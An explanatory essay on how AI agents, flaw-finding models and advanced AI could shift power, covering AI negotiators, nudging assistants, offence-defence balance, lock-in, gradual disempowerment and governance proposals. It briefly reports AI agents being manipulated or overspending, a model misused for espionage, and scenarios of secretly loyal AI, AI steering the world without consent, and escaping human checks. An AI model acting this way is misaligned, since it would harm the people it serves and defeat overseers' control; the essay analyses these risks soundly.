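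How well people do in a negotiation depends a good deal on the quality of the AI agent representing them. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over consumer goods, and found large differences between models. Some agents exceeded their budget or accepted unreasonable prices. In Project Deal, people with a stronger model got better terms, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice. People who don't notice have no reason to complain or change agents.

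Microsoft researchers built a larger simulated market, Magentic Marketplace (2025), with 100 AI customers and 300 AI businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could easily find the right businesses. But the agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering something better. Some agents were also easy to manipulate. In a market like this, whoever controls the order in which offers arrive would have an advantage.

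In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect such agents, if they become common, to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. Agents could also make new kinds of market practical, such as matching systems that require everyone to rank hundreds of options. But whose interests the agents serve will depend partly on whether people bring their own or use ones that a platform lends them.

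Reducing the effort of taking part can also crowd a market. Suppose 1,000 job-seekers each apply to 10 of 100 employers, so that an average employer receives 100 applications. If agents make applying almost effortless and everyone applies everywhere, each employer receives 1,000, and an application no longer shows that the person particularly wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as a question for experiments.

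None of these trials involved harm to outsiders or a party that could gain by refusing to negotiate. Faster bargaining also does not give anyone a reason to reveal what a deal is worth to them, and that missing incentive is the difficulty behind the bargaining theorems. So far, these tools have made it easier to reach small private deals and write statements of common ground, but not yet to control a danger that one party would rather ignore.

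### Keeping the choice but losing the judgement

An AI assistant acting for someone can largely determine what they choose, even if they remain free to choose otherwise. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares such assistants with "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. For example, many more people join a pension plan when their employer enrols them by default, although they can still opt out.

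Koralus distinguishes agency, the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, from autonomy, which requires that the priorities behind one's choices be one's own. An assistant that frames thousands of decisions can increase agency while eroding autonomy, until people live on what he calls "autocomplete". They cannot easily avoid this by refusing to use an assistant, because they would have to compete with people who use one. He also worries that a society steered this way would learn less, since its members would no longer work things out separately and adapt to what they find.

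At the lake, a villager's delegate might accept 1.1 units a year in return for letting the water get dirtier. The villager could still have said no, but if the delegate handles every such offer, she may never ask herself whether she wants to sell the lake at all.

Some of the evidence Koralus cites makes the danger look smaller. He notes that large framing effects are hard to find, that some fade with experience, and that one reanalysis found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for unpublished studies. He uses these findings to argue that nudging is avoidable. They also mean that his fear depends on AI assistants influencing people more strongly than forms and warning labels do. This is plausible because an assistant can adapt its advice to each person.

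His remedy is an assistant that, like Socrates, asks questions to help people examine what they want. This would protect their judgement but take up much of the time that delegates are meant to save. People could reserve such conversations for important decisions and delegate the rest, as long as they, rather than the assistant, choose which decisions are important.

### One person able to harm millions

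Tools that make bargaining easier don't stop someone who doesn't want to bargain. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will one day produce "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could cheaply follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today, but thinks people are likely to discover some if science continues under present institutions.

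Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what defences already exist. A virus that devastates one population may do little harm to another that is immune to it, so the order in which people invent things matters. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. For those, the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to them, which again supports Bostrom's vulnerable world argument for strong central control.

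In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the offence-defence balance, the cost of attack compared with the cost of defence, can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. People often treat the balance as a fixed property of a technology, but in several of the paper's examples, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

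Software flaws illustrate this well. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each search for them independently with the same chance p of finding any particular one. Defenders repair what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found. On average there are 100 × p × (1 − p) of these:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attackers know |
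|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When both sides search badly, better tools help attackers, who find flaws that nobody has repaired. Once both search well, attackers have little left to find. Even in the last row, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is 63 per cent, and one may be enough for an attack to succeed. The calculation also assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find.

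Events in computer security fit parts of this account. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by the American research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average, so this kind of defence could become cheap. Three months later, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

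In April 2026 Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected companies and software maintainers early access so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, and the calculation above leaves out the delay before repair. Anthropic may have chosen well, but it alone decided who could defend themselves first, and the firms and countries it left out had no say.

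Human health is harder to defend than software, because no update can protect everybody overnight and attackers are not limited to a fixed list of existing flaws. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways that screening software often missed. After updates, the software caught an average of 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. NIST's laboratory tests with harmless proteins are also somewhat reassuring, because AI-designed proteins with the right predicted shape did not always function.

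This was a success for defence, but it may not last. Baum and colleagues think screening could prevent most people from obtaining dangerous viruses for many years, but that better protein design will gradually undermine it. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics. The clean indoor air that Buterin proposes has the further advantage of working even if nobody knows in advance which virus is coming.

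Somebody has to pay for such defences. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines. If the defender stops investing, it will not reach the later stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which investment favours the defender.

### Which tools moved the frontier

If a tool would lose its benefit or become dangerous as soon as the wrong people ran it, much of the change it has brought is in who holds power rather than in the trade-off between central control and decentralised coordination.

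| Tool | What it spares people | Who still holds power | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DNA screening | Revealing harmless orders | Whoever keeps the list and issues the certificates | Moved the frontier where suppliers take part |
| Warhead checks | Revealing bomb designs | Neither side alone | None outside the laboratory |
| AI mediators | Long meetings | Whoever trains the model | A small gain when little is at stake |
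| AI traders | Time and haggling | Agent makers and platforms | Cheaper small deals, but an advantage for those with better agents |
| AI that finds software flaws | Monitoring of computer users | Whoever decides who gets access first | Better defence for some, and more power for AI companies |

Warhead checks come closest to a tool that nobody can turn against the other side, but no one uses them yet. Private DNA screening is the clearest practical advance. It lets a government require a check on every DNA order while learning only about the orders that the system flags. Without it, the government would have to read every order itself or trust suppliers to do so.

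The government still has to require suppliers to use the new cryptographic tools. As long as a few suppliers can refuse, an attacker can go to them, and no improvement in cryptography will change that. Against a lone attacker, the tools have so far reduced how much an authority needs to see and control, but someone must still be able to overrule a supplier that refuses.

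## Whether advanced AI leads to a single centre, and whether one could be limited

A government that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders needs inspectors, judges and police officers, any of whom might refuse an unjust instruction. It also needs taxpayers. If AI systems could do most of this work, a government could govern with the cooperation of far fewer people. The same systems might help thousands of independent groups foresee trouble and agree on how to avoid it, or they might speed up competition that none of them controls.

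### Steering without a single ruler

In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024) ask what it would take for anyone to choose the long-run direction of the world. Physics, biological evolution and early culture shaped that direction without foresight. People can plan, but they do it well only on small and medium scales, such as a building or a vaccination campaign. Factory farming, for example, grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat, and many people find it repugnant.

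By "deliberate steering" they mean acting on preferences about the world at large, with enough foresight to anticipate new forces and how they will interact. An agent or coalition with enough power could do this if it met three conditions:

- It understands new forces well enough to shape them as they emerge.
- It cares a good deal about long-term consequences.
- It can coordinate well enough to carry out what it thinks is good.

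The world as a whole falls far short on all three. But whoever met them could prevent any force they did not approve of from rising, and so would probably stay in control for good. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this change the "Choice Transition" and think it is very likely to happen at some point.

Steering the future need not put one ruler in charge. Many people with different aims could make most decisions separately, as long as they could foresee disruptive changes and agree to avoid the ones nobody wanted. If the ten villages realise, five years ahead, that a new tanning chemical will kill every fish, and they agree to keep it out, they have steered their future without a ruler. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate could do the same. A complacent world government that let customs drift, however, would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense without steering anything.

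AI could help meet the first and third conditions by improving forecasts and making negotiation easier. AI systems might also do some or all of the steering themselves, with or without people's consent.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give four reasons why AI may concentrate power. Elites who no longer need workers have less reason to share power with them. A project that gets ahead while progress is very fast could gain a decisive advantage. A small group could use AI to run a large territory without relying on deputies it cannot fully trust. And if AI made leaders more accountable, voters might willingly give them more power. The last reason is much less alarming than the others, as long as the accountability lasts.

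Competition could also get harsher. A company can now behave with some decency and survive, because its rivals cannot expand at will and their owners' and employees' consciences restrain them. AI-run rivals might have neither limit.

Steering is harder for a dispersed group than for a single actor, since the group's members must reconcile their aims and predict one another's behaviour. Suppose steering requires a coordination score of 10, and a large company starts at 8 while the world's governments together start at 3. If a tool adds 3 to both scores, only the company passes 10. Better coordination tools could therefore lead to a single centre even if everyone had them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition will be able to steer before any single actor can seize control. They doubt this is possible today but think it may become possible in time.

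Even a democratic single centre would raise a problem about autonomy. C. S. Lewis feared that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker, even if it gave them wonderful machines. A careful generation could avoid this by leaving some large choices open, but it would have to keep enough control to stop anyone else from closing them.

### Lock-in and the dominant institution

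Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or rulers, becomes extremely hard to reverse. Rulers have often wanted it, but they die, their officials have different aims, and rival states outlast them. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could remove these obstacles. An institution could store a detailed record of its values, use AI systems to act on them, and check those systems against one another. If it also had uncontested military and economic dominance, it might keep its aims for millions of years.

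Checking copies against each other is very effective. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its instructions, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. The chance that two or more become corrupted in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that a majority do is about 0.001 per cent. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A flaw that all the copies shared from the start, such as a mistake in the original values, would pass every check.

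Goldstein and Salib reply that lock-in depends less on technology than on whether a dominant institution could arise. None ever has, and elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the possibility that most great powers agree to create such an institution. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why they would, because pluralist systems give the losers another chance. Groups with different values could have AI systems enforce a permanent bargain between them, but people can already use contracts, laws and elections to make commitments of varying strength and length, and it is unclear why anyone would want the strongest and longest.

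The lack of a precedent is some evidence that advanced AI would not lead to a single centre. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not become a world government. But advanced AI could perhaps collect taxes or staff a police force, which a few bombs cannot do.

The point about consent does not apply to an institution that nobody was asked to approve. William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes how one might develop. Whoever builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the governing board of the project that built it. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99 per cent of the economy, that board would determine what happened to the world next, including whether to give power back to others.

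This route requires an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself rapidly for some time. If progress were slower, competitors could catch up and voters could react, which would make Goldstein and Salib's case much stronger.

They also doubt that lock-in would matter as much as people fear, because markets make people better off even when they are selfish and never become wiser. They acknowledge that lock-in would be more worrying if friendship, art or pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. Permanently mistaken values could then do great harm in a very efficient economy.

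### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anybody winning a race. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. Governments educate children because they need skilled workers and capable soldiers. A ruler has to keep the army reasonably content, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

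Once AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. This doesn't require any AI to plot against people. At first, people may even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Later, they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

Redistribution would make people less dependent on the market but more dependent on a government that needs them less than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units, of which 900 go to the owners of AI and 100 to workers. Ignoring what the owners themselves spend, the state would have to transfer 600 units for households to go on buying 70 per cent of output. Households would then get about 86 per cent of their income from the state, so a remedy for competition would strengthen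 a centre.

Their comparison is with "rentier states", such as oil monarchies, which can ignore most citizens because they live on income those citizens do nothing to produce. Goldstein and Salib answer that the rentier-state theory concerned income from abroad that only a few people help to collect. A state that taxed AI companies at home would still depend on their owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but its government answers to voters. Voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and with that money they would remain the economy's main customers.

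Goldstein and Salib add that if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily have the government expropriate it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the state would depend on the owners of AI. A government that can seize data centres does not need their owners' goodwill, whereas it would struggle to run hospitals if every doctor went on strike. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it is better evidence that democracy can survive such wealth than that a threatened democracy could recover.

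Much of the reply assumes that a government would still have to obey the voters. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could lose its reasons to obey, which include the risk that its own police and soldiers will refuse orders. An automated security force would reduce that risk just as citizens lost their economic leverage. Voters would be much safer if they secured broad ownership of AI, and human control of the security forces, before losing either of these checks.

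Human work may also keep its value for longer than Kulveit and colleagues expect. If every available AI is busy with work worth £100 an hour, it makes sense to leave a £20-an-hour job to a person, even if an AI could do it better. Goldstein and Salib note that wages would fall if high-value work ran out, or if AI systems needed the same scarce resources that keep people alive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A public that saw its influence disappearing might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn governments and public opinion against such an interruption.

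### Time limits, narrow mandates and divided power

If a centre forms, its founders could give it an expiry date. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period unless people renew them, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with rights for AIs or the ownership of space. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living.

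Whether a global authority expires by default makes a large difference to how easily its members can end it. Suppose that every decision about the authority needs the support of two thirds of them. If it lapses unless they renew it, just over a third can end it, whereas if it continues until they repeal it, just over a third can keep it going against everyone else's wishes.

MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

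A charter length that suits satellites may be far too long for AI. If AI compressed a century of invention into five years, a twenty-year charter would cover four centuries' worth of invention. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation.

Founders could also limit what the centre may do. The American consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to own only the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Such a limit is harder to maintain for AI because AI can do many more things than a uranium separation plant. A system that can run a research laboratory can probably also plan a coup. A narrow mandate would therefore be a much more effective limit on an inspectorate that counts chips and measures electricity use than on a body that builds the most capable AI.

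A third option is to divide the centre's powers. Suppose three bodies oversee a project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of a would-be dictator. When urgent action is needed, each also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing it.

| Who must agree before the project acts | Chance that a dictator can direct it | Chance that it fails to take urgent action |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 27% | 0.1% |
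| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three avoids most of both dangers, if the bodies are independent. They would not be if all three relied on the same AI model and somebody secretly made it loyal to one person. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose work MacAskill summarises, discuss this danger as well as those of AI that is openly loyal to a leader and of exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful in a coup. MacAskill's suggested protections include buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, training it to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and restricting access even for senior executives.

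### Who could end the arrangement

All these limits are promises, and a project with sole control of a decisive technology could break them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy, the rich make their promise believable by giving up the power to break it. By the same reasoning, an AI project's promises are believable only if someone outside the project keeps the power to force it to stop.

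MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of chip production. New factories are slow to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose it once the project could make everything it needed. If the charter ran for twenty years and the project could replace its suppliers after eight, the charter would expire twelve years after they lost that power. The founders should therefore set the first renewal while other countries can still withhold something the project needs. Intelsat's members did not have this problem, because owning a satellite network would not have let anyone rule the others.

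Another possibility is to build the AI to stop obeying the board on a fixed date. A system reliable enough to preserve a ruler's wishes for ever should also be able to do this. Outsiders would have to check that the instruction existed, that the system had no hidden loyalties, and that the board could not remove the instruction later. They would also have to trust the system to follow it in an emergency, when the board could most easily justify asking for more time.

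The surest check on a single centre is a second AI project close behind the first, but that also preserves the rivalry the centre was supposed to end. Bostrom's definition requires that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, so a centre that others can still shut down is not yet a singleton. Once others can't shut it down, any time limit on its power depends on its rulers choosing to respect it.

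### Four proposals for governing AI development

Proposals for governing the development of advanced AI differ mainly in what they would centralise:

| Proposal | What it centralises | What stays dispersed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single national or international project | Building and controlling the most advanced AI | Whatever the project chooses to share | Proposals only; the leading American companies remain rivals |
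| A treaty to halt or slow development | Limits and inspection | Ownership and use of permitted AI | A US-China dialogue and an alert channel, but no agreed limits |
| Agreed pacing among developers | The speed of the most advanced work | Companies and their models | Public support from some company heads; a voluntary accord on safety checks |
| Wide access to models | Little by design | Use and modification of models | Open models exist, but the largest data centres belong to a few |

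A single project would centralise control the most. In one version MacAskill considers, the United States builds up a large lead and slows down when progress becomes dangerous. In another, China lets the United States go ahead alone in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its sovereignty. He argues that the United States should be glad to make such a promise, because 80 per cent of very large benefits is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. The two are equal on average, so the argument depends on the same premise as Drexler's Paretotopia, that extra wealth matters less to someone who already has a great deal. China would also have to trust the United States to keep the promise once China could no longer enforce it.

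A joint AI project intended to be careful might speed up AI development at first. According to MacAskill, pooling the chips that companies now hold separately would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. He worries about concentrating so much power, and prefers one of three versions: a leading country with several companies and strong internal checks, a balanced coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. He thinks a project that includes China looks extremely unlikely in the current political climate, but notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars.

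A treaty could let many groups develop AI while putting the limits under common control. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Whoever judged when those conditions had been met would hold much of the power in the arrangement.

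Governments could slow the pace by agreeing to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year. Such limits are easier to check than limits on software research, because factories and power stations are visible and take time to build. MacAskill expects most leaders, including those in Washington and Beijing, to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since they too could lose power. Each side would also probably learn from spies or hackers if the other cheated, and could then do the same.

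How well this works depends on how quickly others discover a breach. Suppose a country secretly speeds up its research to ten times the agreed rate. If others find out after two weeks, its lead is equal to 18 weeks of progress at the agreed rate. If they find out after three months, its lead is 27 months, which might be enough to make their response irrelevant.

Talks between governments have not got as far as limits on advanced AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would take the dialogue forward. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and said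 they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An alert channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, as the Cold War's telephone and telegraph links were meant to, but it does not stop either side from racing to develop AI.

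Developers could also agree on a pace among themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Starting with evaluators is sensible, since companies can hardly keep to a common pace without some way of checking on one another.

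Such an agreement uses up the members' lead over everyone else. If they are nine months ahead and drop to half speed while outsiders keep their pace, the lead is gone after 18 months. Competitors who agree to hold back a product also look much like a cartel. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who is investigating several AI companies, has warned against letting them use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. A public body could reduce that danger by setting the pace itself, but this would mean more central control.

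The White House accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 does not set a pace for AI development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company is to monitor its models, for example to stop them from hacking into other systems, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the company's controls, and a committee of the company's board reviews the results. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that it does not appear to cover the wider industry.

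After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies that signed the AI accord would set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord centralises almost nothing, because each company hires its own auditors. The audits could still be useful if the auditors published what they found.

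Supporters of wide access want to prevent any centre from forming. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who disliked IBM's giant computers and helped to bring about the personal computer. The essay questions whether centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and draws a comparison with bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule. But it acknowledges that AI is moving the other way, towards ever larger data centres, and that the United States is falling behind in open models, which anyone can download and run.

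Open models check a monopoly only if they are not too far behind. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though that estimate is now more than a year old. How much a delay matters depends on the speed of progress. A three-month delay leaves open models with about 70 per cent of the leader's capability if capability on some measure doubles every six months, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

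Access to a model is also less useful without chips to run it on. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a university can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model, so sharing models widely would still leave most of the work that AI does under the control of whoever owned the data centres. Sharing models would not stop a lone attacker either, since the attacker could download an open model and keep it after its makers discovered that it was dangerous.
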